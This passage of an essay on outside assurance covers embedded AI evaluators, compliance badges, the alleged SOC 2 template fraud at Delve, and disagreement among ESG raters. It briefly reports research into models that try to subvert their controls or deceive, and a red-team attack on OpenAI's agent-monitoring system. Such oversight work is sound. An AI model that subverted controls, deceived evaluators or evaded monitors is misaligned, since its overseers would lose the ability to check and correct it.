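OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six of its staff will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's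 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants, and by METR's own account some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. He wrote before the terms were public and before METR published its disagreement over the threshold, but neither changes Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement. METR's main sanction is publicity, whereas Gujarat's auditors reported to a board that could close a plant.

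That sanction has produced some useful work. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks in 2026 attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so donors can pay for independent assessors for at least a handful of companies, but they are unlikely to do so for the thousands of vendors of hiring tools and chatbots.

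Random assignment of auditors would also be hard to copy in AI assurance. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms were working in Gujarat, but few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, and one of them, METR, already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Whether the later stages arrive

A staged scheme can stall at a stage that suits the companies. Once a company has some outside evaluators, or an assurance level to put on its website, customers and lawmakers may stop pressing for more. The next stage also costs more and is more likely to find something embarrassing.

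The OpenAI programme gives sceptics an early example. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. Two months later, when NPR published *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot looked much more restrictive than the promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but sees the announcement as a retreat. He hopes the pilot will lead to the fuller version, though two months is too short to tell whether it will.

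The same doubt applies to the other schemes. Britain's professional register has no date, and the government has already abandoned the purchasing requirement that might have created demand for registered assessors. Nobody has to fund the research that the third and fourth assurance levels depend on. A company could stay at the first level for years and still accurately say that it meets the recommended baseline.

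One answer is to write the later stages into the original rule with dates, as Congress did for car emissions, so that a company wanting more time has to argue for it in public. But Congress already had a way to measure exhaust, whereas nobody has a method for the fourth assurance level. A lawmaker who set a deadline for that level would be relying on the argument for adopting requirements before methods exist.

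The reforms to the assessor's position (a central fund, a ban on companies choosing their own assessors, and a right to publish) need money and legislation but no new science. Lawmakers could require them now for bias audits of hiring tools, while the tests are still being improved. Assessors would then at least be free to report that a test had shown nothing useful.

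## Can a buyer tell a real answer from an empty one?

A purchasing officer rarely meets the assessor. She sees a badge on the vendor's website, a report or a completed questionnaire, and has to infer from it whether anyone did the assessment. Her chances of judging correctly depend mostly on how easily a careless vendor could produce the same evidence.

Suppose a security badge wins a vendor a contract worth 100. A careful vendor already controls access and keeps logs, so passing costs it 20 and it gains 80. A careless vendor would have to spend 150 rebuilding its systems, so it would lose 50. Only careful vendors apply, so even a buyer who knows nothing about security can rely on the badge. Economists call such a badge a signal.

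The signal works because the value of the contract lies between what the badge costs one kind of vendor and what it costs the other. A badge that cost every vendor 90 would be expensive, but it wouldn't help the buyer tell the two kinds apart, because both would still gain 10 from it.

Now suppose someone sells a pack of ready-made policies and evidence that gets any vendor the badge for 6. The careless vendor gains 94. The careful vendor may buy the pack too, because it saves 14. Suppose also that half of 1,000 vendors are careful, and that 95% of the careful and 90% of the careless get the badge. Then 475 careful vendors and 450 careless ones have it, so a buyer who sees the badge should raise her estimate of the chance that the vendor is careful from 50% to only about 51% (475 in 925).

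| Careful vendors with the badge | Careless vendors with the badge | Chance that a vendor with the badge is careful | Chance that a vendor without it is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 95% | 40% | 70% | 8% |
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

In the third row, the lack of a badge is still a warning, but only 75 of the 1,000 vendors lack one. The last row could arise if established vendors skip the badge because their customers already trust them, while unknown and careless newcomers need something to show buyers. The badge would then be a reason for suspicion.

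### SOC 2 as a badge

Software buyers have years of experience with a badge of this kind, the SOC 2 report, which accountants introduced in 2011. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, restricts these reports to readers who know enough about the vendor's system and services to interpret them.

Many buyers want to know only that the report exists. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, describes purchasing teams that demand a SOC 2 report, receive it and move on, because they take an auditor's signature as a sign that no further checking is needed.

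Dozens of software firms now sell tools that help vendors get through the examination. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026) credits these tools with real savings. An auditor can connect one to a client's systems and collect evidence automatically, instead of having the client send dozens of screenshots. But some of the firms promise results in weeks or even hours. Most are not accounting firms and cannot sign a report, so some send their customers to networks of accountants they have built up, often small practices. Their marketing sometimes mentions thousands of reports a year.

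Terry O'Brien, a director at the certifier Schellman, told the magazine that any five reports from a cheap provider are "all exactly the same" apart from the client's logo. O'Brien and the other accountants interviewed compete with these providers, and the AICPA publishes the magazine, so both the sources and the publisher have an interest in this complaint. The tool makers reply that they make SOC 2 more efficient and open it to more companies.

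The referral networks also change who the auditor depends on. In Gujarat, before the trial, an auditor who failed a plant risked losing that plant's fee. Suppose an accounting firm gets 300 clients a year from one software company, at $2,000 each. If it fails too many of them, the software company could stop sending clients, and the firm would lose $600,000 a year. Guidance from the AICPA's ethics staff, quoted by the Journal of Accountancy, tells members to examine any terms that shift professional judgement, access to evidence or "financial dependency" towards the tool provider.

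### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up that sells one of these tools. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), its founders left MIT in 2023 to build it, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, backed by Y Combinator, a prominent start-up accelerator. In March 2026, a customer using the pseudonym DeepDelver accused Delve of faking compliance for hundreds of clients (*Delve*, 2026). The company denies this.

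The post begins with the author's own purchase. Delve's price for SOC 2 started at $15,000 and fell to $13,000 on the first call. When the customer seemed serious about a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added a second certificate (ISO 27001, for information security) and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour. DeepDelver writes that the customer got an automated scan instead of the test.

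According to the post, the platform then offered ready-made policies, ten default risks for the risk assessment, three invented security incidents and minutes of board meetings that had not taken place, all of which customers could accept with a click. Customers could also publish a web page listing their security measures before doing any work. The author's company used that page to win deals, though by the author's account it never put more than half of the listed measures in place.

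The broader accusation rests on a leak. In December 2025 an anonymous sender told hundreds of customers by email that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their audit reports had been open to the public. DeepDelver and people at other client companies analysed the files, which included 494 SOC 2 reports. They found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them, and a sentence with the same grammatical mistake in 492. Some drafts contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the customer had described its own business. The post alleges that audit firms then signed reports like these without checking them.

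Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says the company issues no reports. It says Delve gives auditors access to the evidence and supplies a draft for the customer to edit, then independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final report. Customers can choose their own auditor or take one from Delve's network. The company considers overlapping text normal because most such platforms offer a fixed set of controls based on published standards. It describes the board minutes and policies as starting points that customers are responsible for correcting.

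This explanation accounts well for some of the evidence. Small software companies often rent the same cloud services and adopt the same controls, so their descriptions of themselves should look alike, and any mistakes in a shared template will be copied from one description to the next. The explanation is harder to reconcile with an earlier company article that, according to DeepDelver, claimed no two audit reports were the same.

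The results are harder to explain than the descriptions. Of the 494 reports, 259 were "Type II", in which the auditor tests how the controls worked over a period, here about three months. All 259 listed four controls as untestable because nothing had happened to test them on. No company had recorded a security incident, a significant change among key staff or the departure of a customer. The fourth control, cyber insurance, was also listed as untestable for lack of incidents, although an auditor can check for insurance by asking to see the policy.

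Suppose each company had only a 2% chance of a significant change in key staff during those months. The chance that none of the 259 companies had one would be 0.98 to the power of 259, or about 0.5%. If each company's chance were 5%, it would be less than two in a million. Start-ups change key staff often, so somebody almost certainly wrote those sentences without looking at the companies.

But this calculation applies to the leaked files, which Delve's chief executive described as drafts. If the sentences were placeholders that auditors later replaced with their own findings, the template was clumsy but the final reports could still be sound. The dispute therefore depends on what the auditors did between draft and signature, and comparing the texts alone can't settle that. The post's best evidence on this point is a single account by its anonymous author, a customer with a grievance, of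 receiving a glowing report after accepting evidence known to be false.

### What happened to Delve

Delve's second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, was more conciliatory. In it, chief executive Karun Kaushik apologised to customers and acknowledged that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He announced that Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, had halted any automation that touched the auditors' work, and was offering every active customer a free second audit and penetration test. He also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences and copied internal data for a smear campaign. In December, Delve had blamed the open spreadsheet on human error, in an email that the accuser reproduces. Both accounts could be true, since an attacker could have exploited the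 error.

Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. The Tech reports that one of the founders described this as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers, including the software company Lovable, announced that they were moving to rival platforms.

The free second audits could provide much better evidence than the leak. If Delve or its customers published how many controls passed the first audit but failed the second, under a different auditor, outsiders could see whether the first reports had been accurate. The comparison would have to allow for repairs made in between, and companies with the most to hide might decline a second audit.

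IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that, if the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on attestations that do not reflect real testing. Their customers' purchasing departments had presumably filed those attestations as evidence. The identical sentences came to light because somebody left a spreadsheet open, not because a buyer discovered them.

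### The buyers who looked

Some buyers did catch the author's company. DeepDelver writes that quite a few large customers ticked a box without opening the report or the web page, while others sent their own security questionnaire. Delve's software filled in about 70% of the answers from the company's policies, which described measures that did not exist, including the 200-hour penetration test. The company sent the answers anyway and, in the author's words, "kept our mouths shut".

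Then the stricter buyers asked to see the penetration-test report and the latest risk assessment. The company could not produce honest versions of either, and it lost several deals while it tried to do the work properly.

Delve's defenders and accusers both use the 70% figure. Kaushik cites it as proof that the company's AI works, because the AI automated most of a questionnaire. But the figure measures how many boxes the software filled, whether or not the answers were true.

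Software of this kind also makes a vendor's evidence less independent than it looks. In the author's account, the policies and the questionnaire answers came from the same source, and the public web page listed some of the same missing measures. A buyer might treat three such documents as three separate confirmations. Suppose a careful vendor is twice as likely as a careless one to produce a reassuring document. Three independent documents would then raise the chance that the vendor is careful from 50% to 89%. If all three restate one template, they are no stronger evidence than one document, and the chance rises only to 67%.

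Vendors respond differently to the two kinds of buyer. Suppose a careless vendor hopes to win ten contracts worth 100 each. It could spend 150 on real security, pass honestly and earn 850, which gives it a good reason to improve. Supporters of early requirements expect demand to work this way. But if buyers accept the pack, which costs 6, the vendor would earn 994 without changing anything.

The pack still earns 894 if one of the ten buyers looks closely and declines to buy, but only 794 if two do, which makes real security the better investment. In this example, two careful buyers are enough to make the requirement work for all ten. The other eight get a safer vendor without checking, so each buyer has an incentive to leave the checking to somebody else.

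The numbers are invented, and the answer depends on them. With only two contracts, real security would earn 50 and the pack 194, so the vendor would improve its security only if both buyers looked. This makes it harder for buyers to discipline vendors with few customers. The author's company behaved roughly as the example predicts, scrambling to do the work once its deals were at risk, but it had already sold to customers who did not ask.

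### Reviewing the auditors

The accounting profession has begun to look for the same pattern. Accounting firms in the United States undergo peer review, in which outside accountants inspect a sample of their work. In May 2026 the AICPA alerted its reviewers to SOC 2 practices that rely too heavily on software platforms. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) does not name Delve, but the signs it describes include identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures.

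The AICPA warned reviewers that they often can't detect the problem from a single file. When the timelines look unreasonably short, for example, the reviewer may compare about five engagements from different partners with one another and with the previous year's reports. If a firm has not met professional standards, the reviewer will probably label those engagements "nonconforming". The firm may then have to change its quality controls or have outsiders check its completed work.

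Five reports are enough to reveal copying if a firm copies everything. If it uses a template for only 30% of its clients, five randomly chosen reports have about a 47% chance of including at least two copies, the minimum a reviewer needs to find a match. Reviewers could improve the odds by choosing the reports that took the least time.

Peer review also covers only the firms that take part in it. Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA told the Journal of Accountancy that licensed accountants outside the system who sign fraudulent reports are breaking state law, as are people who pretend to be licensed. State licensing boards are responsible for catching them, but the boards need somebody to report a case, and a vendor that is happy with its cheap, clean report has no reason to do so.

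The AICPA has a second check on peer reviewers, an "enhanced oversight" programme in which a specialist re-examines a reviewer's conclusion about a particular engagement. The institute considers the programme effective but offers no figures in support. An accountant now examines the vendor, a second accountant examines the first, and a specialist examines the second, which is the regress that Power described.

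The institute is also exploring a "SOC Quality Center" that could give participating firms a quality badge, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The signalling model also applies to this badge. If joining meant paying a fee and signing a pledge, careless firms could join as easily as careful ones. If members had to let an outsider repeat the tests in a random sample of their reports, joining would be much harder for a firm that skips its tests.

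Pawlicki says that most vendors hire credible firms and that most firms use the tools properly. That may well be true, but she gives no figures, and buyers need them to know how far to trust an unfamiliar report. An independent reviewer could estimate them by picking a few hundred SOC 2 reports at random and asking each auditor for the working papers.

*AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the AICPA opened a consultation in October 2026 on changes to the criteria auditors use for SOC 2. Better criteria would help honest auditors but do little about the problem alleged at Delve, where the question is whether the auditors tested anything. The same question will apply to the certificate for AI systems that the AICPA is working on with AIUC, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

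### Reading a report for signs of work

A buyer can do some of the peer reviewers' work herself. A SOC 2 report has up to five parts: the auditor's opinion, a signed statement by the vendor's managers that the contents are accurate, the vendor's description of its own system, a list of controls with the auditor's test of each and the result, and anything the vendor wants to add. Only the first and fourth parts record an outsider's work, and the first is mostly standard wording, so the fourth is the most useful part for a buyer who has only ten minutes.

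A buyer can check whether the tests in a SOC 2 report suit the controls. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, suggests in the Journal of Accountancy asking whether the report fits the particular system and whether the controls reflect the risks of the industry. A rushed auditor may rely too much on inquiry, which is asking the client and writing down the answer. "We inquired of management and learned that backups are restored regularly" is much weaker evidence than a note that the auditor watched a restoration on a given date.

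The purchasing officer with sixty vendors can also compare the sixty or so reports she holds. If one report in ten comes from the same template factory, the chance that she has at least two of them is about 99%, and a simple text search would find the match. A garden-centre chain with eight vendors would have only a 19% chance of holding two. Buyers could pool their files, but the restrictions on who may read a SOC 2 report make that awkward. Those restrictions also explain why the Delve reports could resemble one another so closely for so long without anyone outside noticing.

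A search for text copied between reports should cover the parts that ought to differ, such as sample sizes, dates and test results. Matching descriptions of common controls are weak evidence of copying. The method catches careless copying, but it will stop working once copiers know about it, because they could use a language model to reword every report so that no two sentences match.

A report that records problems can be reassuring. Suppose half of all reports are templates that never record a failed control, and 40% of real examinations record at least one. Any report with a failure then comes from a real examination, but a clean report has only a 37.5% chance of coming from one, because 30 of every 100 reports are real and clean and 50 are templates. Linton similarly says that vendors who care about security don't want findings but see them as a chance to improve.

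Buyers can easily make audit reports less informative. If a purchasing department rejects any vendor with a failed control, vendors will look for auditors who never record one. A careful vendor whose auditor found two late access reviews would then lose the contract to one whose auditor didn't check. A buyer who wants honest reports has to accept some reports with failed controls and ask what the vendor did next.

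### Questions that are harder to fake

The signalling model also suggests asking questions that are easier for a careful vendor to answer than for a careless one. Any vendor can tick yes to "Do you rehearse restoring data from backups?" If the buyer asks for the record of the last rehearsal, a careful vendor can find it in a few minutes, while a careless one has to forge a record or run a rehearsal. If she also asks to speak to the engineer who ran it, a vendor that forged the record needs someone else to lie too. The strict buyers in the Delve story simply asked for a document that should already have existed.

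For AI, the equivalent is to ask a vendor of hiring software what its last bias test found and what the staff changed as a result. Vendor C, which tested with paired CVs, could answer the first question in detail but would struggle with the second. Vendor A, which kept no notes, could answer neither without inventing something.

Questioning sixty vendors closely would take three working weeks at two hours each. But a buyer can closely question a random fifth of her vendors each year and tell all sixty in advance that she will. If every buyer did this, a vendor with ten customers could expect two of them to question it each year, which is enough in the earlier example to make real security pay better than the pack. The engineering colleges in Gujarat also repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings.

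This works for backups because everyone knows what a successful restoration looks like. The model assumed that a careful vendor could pass the test at a cost of 20. When no good test exists, careful vendors may have no honest way to pass, and a form that demands "yes" favours the vendors most willing to give that answer.

Suppose a buyer asks whether a chatbot resists prompt injection, and half of the vendors are careful. Half of the careful vendors write "yes" and the other half write "partly", with an explanation. Of the careless vendors, 95% write "yes" and 5% write "partly". A vendor that answers "yes" then has about a 34% chance of being careful, and one that answers "partly" has about a 91% chance. A buyer who keeps only the vendors that answered "yes" rejects half of the careful vendors and only 5% of the careless ones.

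If buyers began to prefer the answer "partly", careless vendors would start writing it too. A careful vendor's explanation would be harder to copy. It might list the attacks that still work, the actions the chatbot cannot take without approval, and the date of the last attempt to break it. A buyer would need someone on staff who can tell whether such a list is plausible.

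## Do raters agree, and do companies change for them?

A buyer with nobody on staff who can judge a vendor's explanation can pay an outsider to score it. Investors have bought scores of this kind since the 1980s, called ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance conduct. Researchers have studied how far the raters agree with one another and whether companies act differently once they are rated.

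### From indicators to a grade

A rater first chooses the scope of its rating, meaning which attributes of a company to judge, such as its pollution or lobbying. For each attribute, it picks indicators, which are facts it can count or score, and then gives each result a weight in the final grade. To judge labour practices, for example, one rater might count how many staff leave each year and another how often employees sue the company.

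MSCI, an American financial-data company, publishes one of the most influential ratings. As Berg, Heeb and Kölbel (2023) describe in *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings*, MSCI scores companies on 37 issues, including carbon emissions, health and safety, and corruption. For each issue, it judges how exposed the company is to a risk and how well the company manages that risk. It weights the issues by how much it thinks they matter financially and compares the total with those of other companies in the industry. It then converts the result, a number from 0 to 10, into one of seven letter grades from CCC to AAA.

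A company can therefore change grade without doing anything. The seven grades cover equal parts of the scale, so the border between BB and BBB lies at about 4.3. A company with a score of 4.4 can drop to BB because its rivals improved, or because MSCI decided that water use matters more than it did last year.

The first customers were specialised investors, including religious organisations. By 2020, more than 3,000 investors with over $100 trillion in combined assets had signed a commitment to take ESG information into account. Spending on ratings rose from $200 million to $500 million between 2014 and 2018, according to a presentation by Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019). *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) counts more than 140 raters worldwide by 2022.

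This demand came before anyone had agreed on what good ESG performance is. A credit rater estimates the chance that a borrower will default, and eventually the borrower defaults or repays. No comparable event proves an ESG rating wrong. Companies also chose among competing reporting standards, many of them voluntary, so raters started from patchy data. Investors who had promised to consider ESG still needed scores, and raters produced them using their own interpretations of the term.

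### Six grades for the same company

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ESG ratings that six prominent raters (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI) gave to the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two raters, which would be 1 if they agreed perfectly and 0 if their ratings were unrelated, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. For credit ratings, the correlation is 0.99. Some companies that Sustainalytics placed in its top tenth scored below average with other raters.

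The raters agreed least about governance, where their scores had an average correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.53 for the environment. This is surprising because governance includes facts that anyone can look up. Even on whether the same person chairs the board and runs the company, the correlation was only 0.59. On lobbying, Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG tended to reach opposite conclusions.

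Other comparisons give different figures but find the same gap. MIT Sloan reports an average correlation of 0.61 for an earlier version of the study, which left out MSCI, one of the two raters that agreed least with the rest. *Peer Groups Matter* cites a newspaper's calculation that one ESG rating explains 13% of the variation in another, compared with nearly 82% for credit ratings.

Two careful raters can rank the same two companies in opposite order. Suppose they score two manufacturers, Alder and Birch, and a higher score means better conduct.

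| Indicator | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 6 | 7 |
| Staff turnover | 9 | 4 |
| Labour court cases | 3 | 8 |
| Lobbying | 1 | 10 |

Two raters judge emissions and labour practices and give them equal weight. They differ only in how they measure labour practices, the first by staff turnover and the second by court cases. The first gives Alder 7.5 and Birch 5.5, while the second gives Alder 4.5 and Birch 7.5.

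A difference in scope can also reverse the ranking. If the first rater keeps its turnover figures and adds lobbying as a third attribute, Alder falls to 5.3 and Birch rises to 7. Changing the weights has less effect in this example, because Birch overtakes Alder on the first rater's original indicators only if emissions count for more than five sixths of the grade.

The real ratings follow a similar pattern. Berg and colleagues sorted all 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and lobbying, and estimated the weight each rater gave to each category. Their reconstructed ratings came close to the originals. On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Under a second statistical method, scope accounted for as much as measurement, but weight still played a minor part. An investor who replaced a rater's weights would therefore still face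 most of the disagreement.

Part of the disagreement about measurement was systematic. A company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with that rater in the others, and this "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. Berg and colleagues suggest that it may arise because raters assign analysts to companies rather than to topics, so an analyst who thinks well of a company scores it generously in every category.

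The raters disagreed even though they were independent of the companies they rated. Investors generally paid for these ratings, so a company had no fee to withhold from a rater that gave it a low score. Gujarat's pollution auditors, by contrast, had an agreed test but were not independent of the companies they audited.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) find that the ratings still contain some signal, especially for the relationship between ESG scores and share returns. If six raters measured the same quality and made independent errors, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that just over half of the variation in a single rating reflected real differences between companies. For the average of all six, the share would be 88%. But the raters measure partly different things, and an average of turnover and court cases may not be what any particular investor cares about.

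Ratings can also be checked against what companies go on to do. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, by Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, does this for KLD, which gives companies "strengths" for good conduct and "concerns" for bad. The concerns summarised past environmental performance fairly well, and companies with more of them polluted slightly more and broke more rules in later years. The strengths did not accurately predict pollution or violations.

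### More information, more disagreement

In *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022) found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. If the disagreement came from a lack of data, we would expect more disclosure to reduce it.

The result held when the study compared each company with itself over time, and when it looked at what happened after new rules forced companies to disclose. These tests were meant to check whether companies with a lot to disclose are simply harder to judge.

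A plausible reason is that raters can interpret a new number in different ways. Suppose a company publishes for the first time that its factories had 30 injuries this year and 40 the year before, and that similar companies average 20. One rater raises the company's score because injuries fell by a quarter, while another lowers it because they are 50% above the average. Before the disclosure, both might have used the same estimate. They would have agreed because neither had the data, so the investor is better informed after the disclosure even though the raters disagree more.

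*Why is corporate virtue in the eye of the beholder?* also finds that raters disagreed more about outcomes than about policies. It is easier to find out whether a company has a policy against bribery than how many bribes its staff pay. Serafeim writes in *ESG*, an article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that most ESG measurement has covered activities rather than outcomes. A rater under pressure to look consistent could easily agree more with others by counting more policies, but its grades would then be less useful for spotting decoupling.

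These findings do not rule out a common reporting format. Christensen and colleagues studied how much companies disclose, while Berg and colleagues recommend that regulators harmonise what companies disclose, so that raters start from the same reliable data. Berg, Jay and colleagues oppose standardising the ratings themselves. They argue that this would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that companies could manipulate and researchers would have no incentive to improve. Sceptics of early AI requirements also worry about fixing weak tests in place.

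### What companies do with a poor grade

A rating could still be useful if it made companies improve. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, expected companies with poor ratings to improve more than those with good ones, especially where improvement was cheap or promised large benefits. They tested this on environmental ratings that guide investors towards "socially responsible" companies, and the poorly rated companies later improved more than others.

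Sharkey and Bromley (2015) also studied KLD's environmental ratings, in industries such as chemicals, mining and electricity. They compared the yearly toxic emissions, in pounds, of companies that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004 with those of companies that stayed unrated. According to Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*, a company tended to cut its emissions once KLD rated it, whatever grade it got, so some companies apparently responded to the attention itself.

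Favourable ratings may worsen companies' ESG performance. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) summarises a study of KLD's first ratings in the early 1990s, in which companies' performance declined after they received a favourable rating.

Berg, Heeb and Kölbel studied a later and much larger market. They examined how investors and companies responded to 4,679 changes in the MSCI grades of 3,665 listed American companies between 2013 and 2020. American share funds with an explicit ESG aim held on average 13.1% less of a company two years after a downgrade than just before it, and 17.1% more two years after an upgrade. Downgraded companies' shares did worse than expected, with the shortfall reaching 3.78% after 19 months. The share price gain after upgrades was smaller and slower.

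Companies' capital spending did not change measurably in the two years after an upgrade or a downgrade. Companies improved their governance after a downgrade, but not their management of environmental or social issues. They let governance deteriorate after an upgrade.

Fund managers appear to have used the grades mainly to comply with their funds' stated aims. They adjusted their holdings slowly, taking up to two years, and responded about equally whether a company's management practices had changed a lot or a little. Of the five ratings compared, only MSCI's explained what the funds held. Using a single rating spared the funds the confusion of conflicting grades, but any mistake by MSCI would affect them all.

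The amount of money that followed the grades was also small. In September 2020 these funds managed $71 billion, less than a thousandth of the roughly $100 trillion managed by investors who had signed the ESG commitment, and they owned less than a tenth of 1% of the average company. A costly reform would have been hard to justify just to attract or keep that money, though a manager who knew only the $100 trillion figure might have overestimated how much a poor grade would cost the company.

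#### Why the studies differ

The KLD studies and the MSCI study measured different events. Sharkey and Bromley studied companies that went from unrated to rated, which may be when managers pay most attention. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel studied changes to existing grades, and the average company had only about 1.3 of these in seven and a half years. A change may also have been unrelated to the company's conduct, in which case its managers would not have known what to fix.

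The samples also differed. The MSCI study covered banks and software companies, which have few emissions to cut, as well as heavy polluters such as chemical companies. An average across all listed companies could hide a strong response among the heavy polluters.

Sharkey and Bromley also used a physical outcome, whereas the MSCI study relied on MSCI's own scores for how well companies manage each issue. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel acknowledge that these scores are part of the grade and may reflect some reforms late, though they think two years is long enough for most reforms to show up. They cite a study by Gantchev, Giannetti and Li in which companies improved their environmental and social practices after bad press. Unlike a downgrade from BBB to BB, news of a spill or scandal gives managers a specific fault to correct.

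The two sides agree most on cost. Chatterji and Toffel expected companies to respond where improvement was cheap, and Berg, Heeb and Kölbel speculate that companies reformed governance because it costs less and causes less controversy than environmental or social reform.

Raters can also move share prices by changing their own methods. Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon (2022), in *Investor Reliance on ESG Ratings and Stock Price Performance*, studied what happened when Sustainalytics reversed its scale so that low numbers became good. The companies had done nothing new, but many small investors, unlike professional fund managers, mistook the lower numbers for bad news. The shares of affected companies fell temporarily, by about 1% a month for a typical drop in the score, and some companies bought back their own shares in response.

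### What Europe requires of raters

*Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) puts the raters themselves under supervision. A study commissioned by the European Commission had found conflicts of interest and opaque methods, and no member state was regulating raters. The rules have applied since 2 July 2026.

Commercial ESG raters now need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), or recognition if they are based outside the European Union. Raters already operating in the EU had until 2 November 2026 to apply, and those that missed the deadline must stop, according to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*. The Austrian regulator FMA says small raters have easier terms for three years. Several had registered on those terms by 13 August, including Creditreform Rating in Germany and Ecomate in Italy (ESMA, *List of registered ESG providers*, 2026).

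A rater must publish information about its methods, models and main assumptions. ESMA can inspect a rater's offices, fine it, or withdraw its authorisation, according to Mondaq's *ESG Ratings Regulation*. The rater must notify a company before rating it for the first time. A rated company can ask to see the data behind its grade and point out factual errors, but the law bars it from influencing the method or the result.

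None of these duties makes two raters measure labour practices in the same way. The regulation aims for ratings that are "comparable where possible" and relies mainly on disclosure and independence. An investor comparing Alder's two grades could now find out that one rater counts staff turnover and the other counts court cases, but she would still have to decide which to trust. Given the evidence that companies' disclosures increased disagreement, there is little reason to expect disclosure by raters to bring grades together, though it should make the differences easier to explain.

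The regulation governs how raters issue and distribute ratings but does not tell investors how to use them. It exempts non-profit organisations that publish ratings free of charge, unless they charge companies for taking part or readers for access. It also exempts academics and journalists who publish ratings for non-commercial purposes, private ratings that only the person who ordered them will see, and ratings made solely for certification.

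### Applying the two tests to AI

A score for an AI developer or vendor also depends on the rater's choice of scope, indicators and weights. Vendor C's careful testing found a gap of 4 percentage points between groups. Suppose a rival, vendor E, has never tested its tool, which has a gap of 1 point. A rater who scores testing procedures would rank C first, while one who scores equal treatment would rank E first. Both would be right about what they measured, but a buyer who saw only the two totals could not tell why they conflict.

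Access to the same facts might not settle such conflicts. METR used Anthropic's internal evidence and thought it plausible that the company's models had crossed a warning threshold, but Anthropic's own assessment differed. Kim and colleagues' procedure for assessing AI systems grades process and outcome separately, so C's careful testing cannot hide its unequal results. They have not yet shown that two independent teams would give the same system the same grades.

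Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters, and a score of 1 is perfect. The six ESG raters scored 0.55, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for drawing even tentative conclusions. If a publisher printed the alpha for its own ratings beside its league table, readers could judge how seriously to take a five-point difference between two developers. Checking agreement item by item would be more useful, because the teams might agree closely on whether a developer has a safety policy but hardly at all on whether the policy works.

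Tracking companies over time is harder when the scorecard changes, as it should when AI changes and better tests appear. Suppose a scorecard with 100 yes-or-no items covers ten developers in its first two years, then replaces 40 items with harder ones and adds four developers.

| | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten original developers, 60 items kept | 33 | 34 |
| Ten original developers, the other 40 items | 22 (old items) | 11 (new items) |
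| Ten original developers, total | 55 | 45 |
| Four new developers, total | – | 30 |
| Published average | 55 | 41 |

The original developers improved slightly on the 60 items that both editions share. The average fell because the new edition added harder questions and more companies, which doesn't show whether any company's conduct got worse. A newspaper would still report that AI developers had become much worse. An average can also rise without any improvement in conduct if a publisher drops the items that most companies fail. A publisher can avoid both errors by reporting the same companies' results on the same items alongside the new average.

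A real gain may also not last. A developer can describe one model's training data in detail and the next model's hardly at all. If the scorecard carries the old answer forward, the company keeps its points for a product that fewer and fewer customers use. A rater would need to score each major new model afresh. Raters also have reason to check high scorers as well as low ones, because there is evidence that companies let governance slip after an upgrade.

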